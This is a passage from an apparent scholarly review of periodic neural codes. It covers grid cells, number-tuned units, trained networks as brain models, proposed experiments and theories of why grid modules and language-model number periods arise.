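The bell-shaped curves used to map the cortex have only one peak, so they would poorly fit a voxel whose response has several evenly spaced peaks. Valério and colleagues kept only voxels for which the curve explained more than half of the variation in the group data, and Cai and colleagues required 30% for their dot maps. Both rules are sensible for finding preferred numbers, but they would tend to discard periodic responses.

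Larger sets of dots do not solve the problem of range, because dots have no last digit and so give no obvious reason to expect a period of 10. Even if such a period existed, an observer who often mistakes 10 dots for 7 or 15 could not reliably tell where in the cycle a set falls. A search for decimal periods therefore needs numerals or spoken numbers, but very few of the recorded neurons respond to these.

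The sixfold fMRI test for grid cells does not apply to a number line either, because it compares movements in many directions and a number line has only two. Researchers could combine two numbers to form a plane, but a sixfold signal would then be evidence of a grid-like code for the plane and would not reveal a period along either number.

Two-digit numbers and mental arithmetic are more promising. Garsmeur and colleagues tested comparisons with every number from 11 to 99 except 55, but measured only behaviour. Even if the pattern of response times repeated every ten numbers, this could be because people read the two digits separately.

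In Kutter and colleagues' 2018 study, patients added and subtracted small numbers to get an answer between 0 and 9, then held it briefly in mind. During this delay, no more neurons responded selectively to the answer than expected by chance. This is little evidence for or against periodic codes, because the recordings showed no code for the answer. Parietal cortex would be a better place to look, since damage there impairs calculation.

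### An experiment that could find one

Researchers could ask people to work out sums with answers between 20 and 79 and record their brain activity before they respond. The sums should not contain the last digit of the answer. For example, 19 + 8 and 51 + 16 have answers that end in 7 (27 and 67), but neither sum contains a 7. People may still say "seven" silently, so the analysis also has to test whether the brain activity represents the last digits as a cycle or as ten unrelated labels.

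These pairs of answers would do this. The last column gives their similarity on a period-10 circle, from 1 for the same point to −1 for opposite points.

| Answers | Difference | Last digits | Similarity on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 67 | 40 | 7 and 7 | 1.00 |
| 24 and 65 | 41 | 4 and 5 | 0.81 |
| 29 and 70 | 41 | 9 and 0 | 0.81 |
| 27 and 72 | 45 | 7 and 2 | −1.00 |

The ratios of the numbers are similar in all four pairs, so a magnitude code would make the two numbers in each pair about equally different. Separate labels for the last digits would make only 27 and 67 alike. If the brain ordered the last digits on a line from 0 to 9, 29 and 70 would be the least alike. Only a cycle predicts that 29 and 70 are as similar as 24 and 65, because it puts 9 next to 0.

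A full experiment would need many such pairs. Researchers could fit the circle to the activity for some decades and test it on others, much as Fu and colleagues tested their probes on held-out numbers. They should also test periods of 9 and 11, which would not be expected from decimal notation, as grid-cell studies check for fourfold and fivefold patterns. Including all recorded neurons, not only those with a preferred number, would avoid discarding periodic cells at the start.

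With fMRI, signals from neurons at different phases may cancel out within a voxel, as with grid cells. Adaptation could avoid this problem. It relies on neurons responding less to a repeated stimulus and recovering their response when a different one appears. Valério and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob and Nieder used adaptation to study fractions. After people had seen one fraction repeatedly, the recovery in anterior parietal cortex depended on how much the next fraction differed from it in size.

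The same design could use two-digit numbers to test for a periodic code. After many repetitions of 39, a code for magnitude alone predicts more recovery for 50 than for 44, because 50 is further from 39. A period-10 code predicts less, because 0 is next to 9 on the cycle of final digits and 4 is opposite it. If the brain has both codes, recovery should grow with distance overall but dip whenever the distance is close to a multiple of 10. The brain's periods might not follow the decimal system, so researchers would also have to test other spacings, including ones that are regular on a logarithmic scale.

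## Networks built or tested as models of the brain

Researchers can train an artificial network on a task that animals face and then check whether it develops cells like those in the brain. If a network learning to track its position develops cells that are active at points on a triangular lattice, the task might also explain the lattice in rats. Two groups reported grid-like cells in such networks in 2018, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the grids came from the task or from the designers' choices. A similar question arises for number, because some image networks contain number-tuned units before any training.

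### The first networks with grid-like cells

Most of these models are recurrent networks, in which the activity at each step depends on earlier steps. Researchers simulate an animal wandering around a box and train the network to report the animal's position from its velocity at each step, a task called path integration. The training rewards only an accurate position, not a lattice. Some other models have periodic cells by design, so they cannot show whether training produces such cells. *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory network of this kind.

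Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to report x and y coordinates. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some units fired in a grid, though often a square one, and others fired in parallel bands. In the same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger system that learned from rewards, and they reported hexagonal grid cells. (A triangular lattice is also called hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours.)

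Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) re-examined both networks in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* and found that neither matches the brain well. Banino and colleagues' most grid-like units had no more sixfold symmetry than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal left the training box through a gap where a wall had been, the units usually kept the values they had at the boundary, whereas real grid cells keep firing at new places.

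Sorscher and colleagues trained simpler recurrent networks to report position through a set of simulated place cells. They varied the shape of the place cells' target activity and whether the network's own units could have negative activity, although firing rates cannot be negative. In some networks, each place cell's target activity was a broad bump. In others, it was high at the preferred place, fell below zero in a surrounding ring, and returned to zero further away. This second shape is called a "difference of Gaussians" because it results from subtracting a wide bell curve (a Gaussian) from a narrow one.

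| Target place cells | Negative activity allowed | Pattern the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | yes | square grid |
| Bump with surround | yes | irregular, roughly periodic patches |
| Bump with surround | no | hexagonal grid |

The same results appeared in a version of Banino and colleagues' system and in a single-layer network that does not path integrate. In the single-layer network, the hexagons can only come from the targets and the requirement that activity not be negative.

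Sorscher and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the activity of the target place cells as a sum of waves. All three networks have to reproduce this activity from their internal units with little error, which favours the strongest waves in the targets. A plain bell curve consists mostly of very long waves. Subtracting a wider curve removes these and leaves waves of intermediate length as the strongest. For example, if the narrower curve has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the wider one has a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the two have equal total weight, the strongest waves are about 65 cm long. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another form a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 75 cm. The targets therefore contain the period before training begins, much as decimal text contains a period of 10 before a language model reads it.

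The theory also covers the shape of the lattice. Dordek and colleagues (2016), who first obtained hexagons from targets of this kind, argued that a hexagonal pattern needs a smaller constant added than a square one to keep activity from going below zero. Two waves at right angles add up to values between −2 and 2, so the network has to add 2. Three waves at 60 degrees can add up to values between −1.5 and 3, so it has to add only 1.5, even though the pattern varies more.

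### Thousands of networks, very few grids

An early version of this theory appeared in 2019. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) responded in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that path integration does not generally produce grid cells. They analyzed more than 11,000 networks, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and write in their own summary that trained networks "almost always" solve the task but "almost never" learn grid-like representations. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) likewise reports that "very few" formed grids without added constraints. In one comparison of targets, grid-like cells appeared only with a difference of softmaxes, a variant of the bump with a surround.

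The share of networks that form grids depends on which settings the researchers try. A survey with more surround targets would have found more grids, so the low share does not measure how likely evolution was to produce them. It still refutes the claim that learning to path integrate is enough to produce grids.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory does not make that simple claim. In their theory, the surround and the ban on negative activity are both essential, so most other networks should have no hexagonal grids. The group made this argument in a 2022 reply, and Schaeffer and colleagues published two more critiques in 2023. One of these, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Others continued to side with Sorscher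 and colleagues. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) credits them with clarifying the controversy.

Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for particular settings rules out these models, since the brain could use those settings. They worry more about the targets, because recorded place cells fit a plain bell curve better than one with a surround, and many targets that resemble real place cells more closely produce no grids in this framework.

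*eLife* published Dorrell and Whittington's review in July 2026 with comments from three reviewers. One made the more general point that researchers who adjust a network until grid cells appear cannot also use those cells as strong evidence that the network's task is what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that almost every theory has parameters and may be correct only within a certain range. That is reasonable, but such a theory then needs tests that nobody tuned it to pass. Another reviewer mentioned one such test, based on the slight differences in orientation and spacing between recorded cells from the same module. Sorscher and colleagues' network has loosely similar variation.

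### What path integration contributes

Later networks clarify what path integration contributes. Pettersen and colleagues (2024) obtained hexagonal grids without place-cell targets or path integration by training a network so that its activity patterns for nearby places were the right distance apart. The grids fell into two groups with orientations 30 degrees apart, as they do in Dordek and colleagues' model, but real modules do not show this pattern. Adding path integration to either approach makes all the grids line up. Path integration therefore seems to explain why the cells in a module share an orientation, but other constraints produce the hexagons.

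Path integration may also make some of the designers' constraints unnecessary. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) describes a model that represents the starting position as a point on a torus. Without path integration, the model needed extra constraints on the size of the torus and on the network's capacity to form hexagonal patterns. When the researchers added a recurrent network that tracked movement, the patterns formed without either constraint.

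Schaeffer and colleagues, who had criticized earlier design choices, obtained better grids with different ones in 2023. They trained a recurrent network that formed several modules with aligned grids. They used no place-cell targets, but they required the network's activity to be non-negative and to have a fixed total strength. They also trained the network to keep distant places distinct, preserve short distances and limit how much capacity it used.

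Networks can also path integrate without grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that has none, and presents this as evidence that other spatial cells can support path integration. Changing the task can also weaken grid cells. When Redman, Acosta and colleagues trained networks to track more than one moving agent, they found weaker grid cells, stronger responses to the edges of the box, and cells tuned to the agents' relative positions.

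Current evidence suggests that networks reliably learn grid cells if they have to path integrate, represent position accurately and keep activity low and non-negative. Dorrell and Whittington defend roughly this view, although they say the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear. Most networks form only one grid module unless their designers build in more.

### Band cells and conjunctive cells

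A network can have convincing grid cells but barely use them. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained Sorscher and colleagues' network in three simulated rooms. The rooms had the same shape, but the place cells had different preferred places in each.

A group of 604 of the network's 4,096 recurrent units together traced a torus in all three rooms. Most were band-like cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the most grid-like firing, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

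Schøyen and colleagues then removed units and measured how well the network tracked position. Removing the most grid-like units impaired tracking about as much as removing random ones, while removing band-like units impaired it far more. After they removed 200 band-like units, the torus broke down and the network could hardly path integrate.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. In their network, velocity signals go first to the band cells, the band and grid cells then integrate movement together, and the grid cells output the location. Grid cells play a larger role here than Schøyen and colleagues found, but band cells are central in both studies.

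Band cells can path integrate by splitting movement on a floor into movements along separate lines. Suppose one group of band cells has stripes 60 cm apart, and the animal takes a 10 cm step at 60 degrees to the direction in which that group measures distance. The step covers 5 cm in that direction, so the group's phase advances by 30 degrees. A second group with the same spacing that measures distance in the direction of the step advances by 60 degrees. Each group needs only a ring of cells and a way to push activity around it, and the two phases together give a position on a torus. The network can then add up the outputs of band cells to make grid cells, and the surround in the target place cells makes this more likely.

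The brain seems to do this differently. One layer of the entorhinal cortex contains conjunctive cells, which fire at the points of a lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading model of the grid system, each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice. When the animal heads east, the east-facing conjunctive cells become active and excite grid cells whose lattices lie slightly further east. The activity therefore moves across the module in step with the animal, so the grid cells and conjunctive cells do the integration themselves.

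The model predicts a specific shift in the connections from conjunctive cells back to grid cells. Vollan and colleagues (2025) estimated these connections from spike timing and found the shift, which Dorrell and Whittington consider strong support for the model. No trained network is known to path integrate in this way. In some of the most successful trained networks, the designers make the connections change with each movement, so no cell needs to represent heading, and conjunctive cells cannot appear.

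The account of the brain has gaps too. Animals do not always face the way they are moving, and entorhinal cells represent where the head points. If a rat looks left while walking straight ahead, a head-direction signal would shift the activity in the wrong direction. Dorrell and Whittington reply that recent work by Vollan points to two parallel circuits, one of which follows an internal sense of direction instead of the true heading. All three reviewers also thought the review overstated the experimental link between grid cells and path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agreed, so they no longer fully defend their description of the behavioural evidence as "specific and strong".

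Chu and colleagues propose that the brain may also use band cells, which would pass their results on to grid cells. Recordings have not yet ruled this out. In the mouse study *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, researchers could read movement from grid cells in the dark, but they say that path integration could take place either in the grid network or before it.

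Schøyen and colleagues found a torus in their network using methods similar to those that Gardner and colleagues used on rats. In rats, the grid cells themselves form the torus, but the network's torus came from other units, and its most grid-like units did not form any simple shape. Finding a lattice and a torus in both systems is therefore not enough to show that they path integrate in the same way.

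### Number-tuned units in image networks

The networks used to model number are mostly image classifiers, and the cells of interest are number-tuned. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, trace this work back to Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), who trained a network to reconstruct pictures of 1 to 32 rectangles. The responses of some units rose or fell as the number of rectangles increased, although the training never required counting.

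Nasr and colleagues (2019) found units with preferred numbers in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. They suggested that a sense of number could arise from ordinary visual experience. Kim and colleagues (2021) found similar units in untrained networks with random weights, so training in object recognition is not necessary for this tuning. The tuning could plausibly come from how such networks combine signals. Adding dots to an image changes the amount of contrast, which makes some units respond more and others less. A later unit that adds these responses together can respond most strongly to an intermediate number of dots.

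Zhang and Wu questioned how these studies identified number-tuned units. Selection is difficult in networks of this size because if a statistical test wrongly accepts 1% of the units in a layer of 40,000, noise alone will produce 400 apparent number units. Testing the chosen units on new images would remove most of these. Mistry and colleagues were concerned that the earlier studies could not show what happens to number-tuned units when a network learns about number, because they tested number comparison by training a second network or a classifier on the units' output and left the units themselves unchanged.

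Mistry and colleagues therefore trained the whole network, which had already learned to recognise objects, to label pictures of one to nine dots with the right number. Its four main layers were named after three visual areas (V1 to V3) and the intraparietal sulcus (IPS), a part of parietal cortex involved in number. They balanced the size, area and density of the dots so that no single visual cue gave the answer. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 13.1%, near the 11% expected from guessing, to 99.6%.

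Few of the original number units kept their role. The table covers units that responded to number but not to visual features such as dot size.

| Layer | Kept their preferred number | Switched to another number | Lost their selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 14.5% | 19% | 66% |
| V2 | 17.2% | 27% | 56% |
| V3 | 6.1% | 23% | 71% |
| IPS | 2.9% | 17% | 80% |

Mistry and colleagues found that removing the surviving units from the IPS layer did not reduce accuracy, while removing all the other units in that layer reduced it sharply. So the number units that exist before training are not the basis of this network's later skill, and their resemblance to neurons in the brain is weak evidence about how animals or children learn number.

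Mistry and colleagues also write that their results may help to explain how children's mental number lines change from logarithmic to "cyclic and linear". "Cyclic" here appears to describe a pattern of errors rather than a periodic code. When children place numbers on a line, their errors can swing between too high and too low from one reference point to the next, typically the ends and the middle. This reading fits Mistry and colleagues' finding that the trained network represented numbers partly by their distance from such points, including the midpoint. A child who places 30 too far to the right and 70 too far to the left still treats them as different numbers on one line, not as the same phase of a cycle.

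### Tuning for rank in people and networks

Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin (2026), in *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing*, compared responses in people and image networks to rank, the position of an item in a series, such as first or third. They scanned people at 7 tesla and found areas of parietal and premotor cortex that responded most strongly to a particular rank. The tuning was broader for later ranks, and less of the cortex was tuned to them. The tuning did not extend to symbols for rank. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, showed similar tuning after training on visual tasks that did not involve rank.

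A compressed magnitude code predicts broader tuning at higher values, and this broadening also occurs for numbers of dots. The match between people and networks is therefore good evidence that both represent early positions more precisely, but little evidence of how they do so. Kim and colleagues' result makes untrained networks an important comparison too. If they have the same tuning, the match may come from how image networks combine signals rather than from anything they learn.

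### What similarity scores can establish

Researchers often compare a model and a brain with a single score instead of looking for particular cells. In similarity analysis, they take a set of stimuli, such as the numbers 1 to 9, and measure how different the activity is for each of the 36 possible pairs, first in the network and then in the brain. They then correlate the two sets of differences. The method does not require matching units to neurons, so it is practical for systems with different numbers of cells.

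Comparing two codes by correlating their distances can give a high score even when the codes differ. A logarithmic scale puts 1 and 2 almost six times as far apart as 8 and 9, yet its distances have a correlation of 0.85 with those on a linear scale across all 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9. With noisy brain data, a researcher could easily mistake a score like this for evidence of a close match.

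In regression, researchers predict each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network units' activity and test the prediction on new data. A good prediction shows that the network contains information that a weighted sum can use to predict the neuron, but not that any single unit responds like it.

An ideal grid cell's lattice is made up of three waves, each of which is the firing pattern of an ideal band cell. The firing of six band cells, two for each direction with phases a quarter of a cycle apart, is enough to predict the firing of every grid cell in a module perfectly. Conversely, a weighted sum of grid cells with evenly spread phases can reproduce the firing of each band cell.

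Similarity analysis cannot separate them either. For both kinds of cell, the squared distance between the activity at places x and y is proportional to

3 − cos(k₁·(x − y)) − cos(k₂·(x − y)) − cos(k₃·(x − y)),

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ give the directions and frequencies of the three waves. A network with only band cells would therefore get a perfect score against a module of ideal grid cells. Real cells are less regular, but the example shows that neither score tests which cells carry the code.

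Sorscher and colleagues' trained networks fitted recordings from the entorhinal cortex significantly better than hand-designed models did, partly because the networks had a more realistic mixture of cells. But the trained networks lack the conjunctive mechanism that the brain appears to use and that the hand-designed models include. Their better fit therefore reflects the variety of their responses and doesn't show that movement updates those responses as it does in the brain.

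Low scores can be more informative, because a network that cannot predict reliable recordings lacks something that the brain represents. Researchers can also compare several models on the same data, as Sorscher and colleagues did. But to separate band cells from conjunctive cells, they had to remove units from networks and estimate connections in the brain.

### A spiral code for the order of sounds

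Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, combined interventions on a network with recordings from people. "Gum" and "mug" have the same three phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, so a listener has to represent the position of each one as well as its identity.

One study examined a small recurrent network that another group had trained to repeat the 30,000 most common English words. The network could also repeat 97.25% of made-up words correctly. As it reads a word, each phoneme changes the network's activity. Under an earlier proposal, the onion hypothesis, the direction of this change represents the phoneme's identity and the size represents its position in the word, with smaller changes for later phonemes.

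The changes did get smaller, but the direction of the change for a given phoneme differed more as its positions moved further apart. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which the changes shrink and also turn by a fixed angle with each position. They divided the network's 256 dimensions of activity into 128 planes and allowed a different turning speed in each.

To test the spiral, the researchers edited the network's activity after it had read a word, then let it produce the word. To turn "ant" into "ast", for example, they subtracted the vector for N and added the vector for S, each scaled and rotated for the second position. Edits based on the spiral produced the intended word more often than edits based on the onion, even though the onion version had more adjustable values (1,024 compared with 896). A control showed that the advantage came from the rotation. The edits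 failed more often when the new word broke the sound patterns of English, so the code also depends on which sequences the network was trained on.

The human data came from electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech. Twenty people listened to 152 short sentences, but only 9 participants had electrodes that responded to sound, 59 in total. Momeni and colleagues measured how much the response changed from one phoneme to the next within a word. The change was smaller for later phonemes, as both hypotheses predict. Later phonemes are also easier to guess, and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, but the change still shrank when the researchers controlled for how predictable each phoneme was.

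The directions also gave partial support. Changes for two consonants were similar, as were changes for two vowels, while changes for a consonant and a vowel were nearly unrelated. This is a much coarser test than the network test, which compared individual phonemes.

The recordings thus support the magnitude part of the code but do not test the rotation. The magnitude result also has another possible explanation, because neurons often respond less as a sound continues, whether or not they represent position. The network and brain measurements also differ. The network's activity accumulates the whole word so far, and each change adds to that record. For the brain, the researchers subtracted the average response to one phoneme from the average response to the next, and these responses need not accumulate anything.

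Like the number helix, the spiral combines rotation with a magnitude, and its different turning speeds are comparable to the helix's different periods. A repeating code would return to the same direction after a fixed number of positions, but most words are too short to show whether the spiral does. Testing for the rotation in people would require comparing the same phoneme at several positions. The study had 1,110 usable responses, fewer than 30 per phoneme on average before dividing them by position, so this test will need much longer recordings.

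## Theories of why periodic codes arise, tested against both codes

The periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models come from decimal notation, and navigation networks form grids only under certain constraints, but neither finding explains why a network would use cycles at all. Researchers have proposed three main reasons: cycles let a few cells represent many distinct values, they make a value easy to update, or they result automatically from regularities in the data.

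### Many positions from few cells

Rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre, but the grid spacings that researchers have measured are mostly below a metre. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, asked how far an animal could walk before all its modules returned to the same phases. Suppose there are N modules with spacings of about λ, and noise blurs each phase by a fraction δ of the cycle. Each module then has 1/δ distinguishable phases, and N modules have at most (1/δ)^N combinations. A new combination appears about every λδ, so the range D can be at most about

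D ≈ λ · (1/δ)^(N − 1).

The real range is shorter because some combinations nearly repeat early. With spacings of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, for example, the phases all return to exactly zero only after more than 23 metres. But after 108 cm they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm, so a decoder that is uncertain by 1 cm cannot distinguish that position from the start.

Fiete and colleagues therefore calculated the range numerically, for movement along a line. Twelve modules with spacings from 30 to 74 cm, each with five distinguishable phases, could specify position to within 6 cm over a range of 2,000 metres. The range still grew exponentially with the number of modules, with an exponent 0.62 times the ideal one. They estimate that about 50,000 grid cells could cover an area of 2 by 2 km, and that covering it with place cells that have one preferred place each would take about 10 billion cells.

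Twelve modules is probably too many for a rat. Stensola and colleagues estimated that a rat has fewer than ten, and by Fiete and colleagues' own scaling, eight would cover only about 40 metres. If each module encoded phase more precisely, the range would be longer, so the capacity argument depends heavily on how noisy the modules are.

Spare capacity can also correct errors. For example, suppose an animal never goes beyond position 250 and its position is encoded as phases in cycles of 15, 17, 19 and 22 positions. Any two phases are enough to locate it, since even the two shortest cycles distinguish 15 × 17 = 255 positions. At position 200 the phases are 5, 13, 10 and 2. If noise changes the 13 to 14, no position up to 250 matches all four phases. If a decoder leaves out the 14, the other three phases match position 200. If it leaves out any other phase, the remaining three match no position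 in range, so it can identify both the faulty phase and the correct position.

Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared the precision of a grid code with that of a code in which each cell has one preferred place. Both had the same number of neurons and covered the same range R. They used Fisher information, which measures how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate position from noisy activity. For equally wide tuning relative to the cycle or the range, the grid code has more by a factor of

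(R / λ)².

With a range of 20 metres and a spacing of 50 cm, the factor is 1,600, which would allow errors up to 40 times smaller. The actual gain is lower because correcting large errors requires some loss of local precision. Sreenivasan and Fiete treated the brightness of every pixel in a picture as a position, then added noise and decoded the result 20 times in a row. The ordinary code left the picture badly degraded, while a grid code with 18 periods kept it close to the original. Path integration is also a repeated process, in which small errors would add up without correction.

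Sreenivasan and Fiete also discuss combining one cycle with a cell whose activity rises steadily, much like the straight direction of the number helix. They argue that this works badly over a long range because the rising signal is too coarse to show which repeat of the cycle a value falls in. With a period of 10, the straight direction has to be accurate to within 5, which is 5% of the range for numbers up to 99 but only 0.5% for numbers up to 999. Adding a cycle with a period of 100 would relax this requirement.

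### Why the spacings might grow by a constant ratio

In Fiete and colleagues' account, all the spacings can be similar, and the range is much longer than the largest one. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, assume instead that the largest spacing is about as long as the range. The module with that spacing gives a rough position, and each smaller module refines it, as successive digits do in a written number. On an 8-metre track, for example, two cells can indicate which half the animal is in, two more which quarter, and two more which metre. This takes six cells, whereas place cells would need eight, one for each metre.

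To avoid ambiguity, each module has to narrow the position down to a single cycle of the next smaller one. If every spacing is r times the next, each module needs a number of cells proportional to r, and reaching a resolution of R distinguishable positions takes log R / log r modules. The total number of cells is therefore proportional to

r / ln r on a line, and r² / ln r on a floor.

The first expression is smallest at r = e (about 2.72) and the second at r = √e (about 1.65). The table shows how many extra cells other ratios require.

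| Ratio between spacings | Extra cells on a line | Extra cells on a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 142% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 53% | 7% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 2.72 | 0% | 36% |
| 10 | 60% | about 700% |

With a more realistic model of neurons, Wei and colleagues predict a ratio between successive grid spacings of 1.4 to 1.7, and the averages from recordings fall in that range. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of neurons needed to encode position on a floor at a given resolution barely changes for ratios between 1.4 and 2. Natural selection would therefore have only weakly favored one of these ratios over another.

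It is also uncertain whether the ratio is constant. Dorrell and Whittington point out that few experiments have measured several modules in one animal. They add that a model of how modules develop predicts unequal ratios, which seem to fit about as well as a constant ratio. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* describes a related controversy about whether the code's efficiency depends on finely tuned spacings.

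Silencing one module could distinguish the two capacity theories. If the modules are nested like digits, losing the one with the largest spacing should leave small movements intact but make the animal confuse distant places. Fiete and colleagues predict that losing any few modules beyond the spare ones would impair navigation equally at all distances longer than the modules' spacings. Wei and colleagues prefer nesting partly for anatomical reasons. Neighbouring parts of the entorhinal cortex connect to neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, so each part of the hippocampus may receive input from only a few adjacent modules and would have to work out the position from those.

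### One rule for every step

Capacity alone doesn't explain why all the cells in a module share one lattice. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, derive this from movement. Let g(x) be the list of all the cells' activity at position x. They require that for each step d there is one matrix W(d) that updates the code correctly from any starting point:

g(x + d) = W(d) g(x).

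For example, on a circular track with ten equally spaced positions, ten steps of one position bring the animal back to where it started, so applying W(1) ten times must leave the code unchanged. Such a matrix splits into separate parts that each rotate their share of the code by a fixed angle. Ten rotations must make a whole number of turns, so each angle must be a multiple of 36 degrees. The code can therefore contain only a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 positions.

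For a wave that goes round the track k times, with ω = 2πk/10, the update follows the angle-addition formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J. The cosine, for example, becomes

cos(ω(x + d)) = cos(ωd) · cos(ωx) − sin(ωd) · sin(ωx).

The multipliers cos(ωd) and sin(ωd) depend on the step d but not on the position x. For k = 1, moving three steps always produces a rotation of 108 degrees, whether the animal goes from 4 to 7 or from 9 around to 2. Zhou and colleagues found spikes in GPT-2-XL at four of the five permitted periods.

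On a continuous circle, any whole number of waves is possible. On a floor, each wave also has a direction, and the code becomes

g(x) = a₀ + Σ [aᵢ sin(kᵢ · x) + bᵢ cos(kᵢ · x)],

where kᵢ gives the direction and frequency of a wave and the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ determine how strongly each cell takes part in it. Every wave uses up two dimensions of activity, so N cells have room for fewer than N/2 waves.

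The movement rule alone permits much more than grid cells. Random mixtures of waves satisfy it, and so do place cells on a ring, where each step passes the activity to the next cell. A number line with a constant added also satisfies it, because the same matrix takes (1, x) to (1, x + d) for every x. A helix, which combines a straight direction with circles, can therefore satisfy it too. Dorrell and colleagues exclude the straight direction by treating the floor as part of a very large torus, on which activity can't keep rising.

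### From waves to grid modules

Dorrell and colleagues derive grids from waves by also requiring that firing rates can't be negative, that each cell's total activity is limited, and that different places produce different activity. A constant background uses some of that limited activity without helping to distinguish places, so the best code needs as little background as possible.

A single wave, cos θ, falls to −1, so it needs a background of 1 to keep the cell's activity from going negative. Adding half a wave of twice the frequency, ½ cos 2θ, raises the lowest point to −0.75, so the cell needs less background even though its activity varies more. Further waves at multiples of the same frequency continue this trend and turn the smooth wave into a row of separate bumps. On a floor, the bumps form a lattice of firing places. Since the population has room for only a few waves, the most efficient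 way to build many such cells is to reuse the same waves with different phases, which produces a module.

Telling distant places apart favours long waves, but shorter ones are better for telling places apart within the limited area the animal visits. A triangular lattice fits more waves into the band between these limits than any other lattice.

A single module repeats too often, so several modules help, but only if their spacings are not in a simple ratio. Lattices of 40 and 60 cm return to the same pair of phases every 120 cm, whereas lattices of 40 and 57 cm do not return to exactly the same pair until 22.8 metres. The theory also predicts that neighbouring modules should differ in orientation by about 3 to 8 degrees, and a rough comparison with Stensola and colleagues' recordings supports this.

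The theory wrongly predicts that firing fields form a regular lattice in three dimensions. In flying bats and climbing rats, the fields are irregularly placed. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that navigation in three dimensions is suboptimal, but the same explanation would fit any animal that violated the prediction.

*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence code* derives lattices from movement without matrices. It assumes that the active cell and the animal's velocity determine which cell fires next. If an animal keeps walking east, some cell must eventually fire again, because there are finitely many cells. The sequence must then repeat, because the same cell and direction always lead to the same next cell. If all directions must also be represented equally well, each firing place needs six neighbours, which gives a triangular lattice. *eLife*'s editors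 called the evidence solid but noted that it "rests on several key assumptions". Dorrell and Whittington add that the argument treats cells as either on or off and has difficulty explaining several modules.

### When grids are the best code

Dorrell and Whittington compared codes by computing which one is best under different requirements. When neurons are plentiful, ordinary place cells win every time, even if the code has to support path integration. When neurons are scarce, the result depends on movement and on how the rest of the brain decodes the position:

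| Decoding | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one firing place | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several random firing places | Several grid modules |

Decoding matters because neurons are scarce, so each one has to help represent many positions. With one cell per position, N cells can represent N positions, and a weighted sum is enough to decode them. Using a different combination of cells for each position allows up to 2^N positions, but every cell is then active at many of them, so the decoder needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, to detect each combination.

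If the brain only had to represent position, random firing places would work better than grids. When an animal moves by one full lattice spacing, every cell in a grid module returns to its earlier activity, so the module can't distinguish the two places. Cells with randomly scattered firing places rarely all repeat their activity in this way. The shared lattice becomes worthwhile only when the brain also has to update the position, because the same update rule works everywhere. The advantage of random firing places is a serious objection to the theory that capacity alone explains grid cells.

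The evidence for several modules is narrower than the table suggests. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the same measure of how well a code distinguishes positions. In this measure, the penalty for a pair of positions x and x′ is proportional to

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²).

The penalty is large for positions with similar activity and almost zero once their activity differs by much more than σ. Making already distinct activity patterns more different therefore barely reduces the penalty, so training mainly separates positions whose activity is still similar. Simpler measures reward any increase in distance and produce at most one module.

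It is hard to say which cell of the table applies to a language model. Llama 3 has 1,000 single-token numbers and more than 1,000 coordinates in each embedding, so each number could have its own direction, like a place cell. But the same coordinates also have to represent every other token. The model computes its scores for possible next tokens by linear decoding, as weighted sums, but the layers before that are nonlinear. The theory also assumes that activity can't be negative, whereas embeddings can have negative values.

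### Waves from distances in the data

A network might also have waves without needing them for anything. Karkada and colleagues start from how often two words appear near each other. If P(i) is how common word i is and P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together, they define the association between the words as

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

An entry of M is zero if the two words occur together only as often as chance predicts. Simple word-embedding methods learn M's leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of its variation. Karkada and colleagues assume that, within a family of words, each entry depends only on the distance between the two words. January and February, for example, should be as strongly associated as November and December, because each pair is one month apart.

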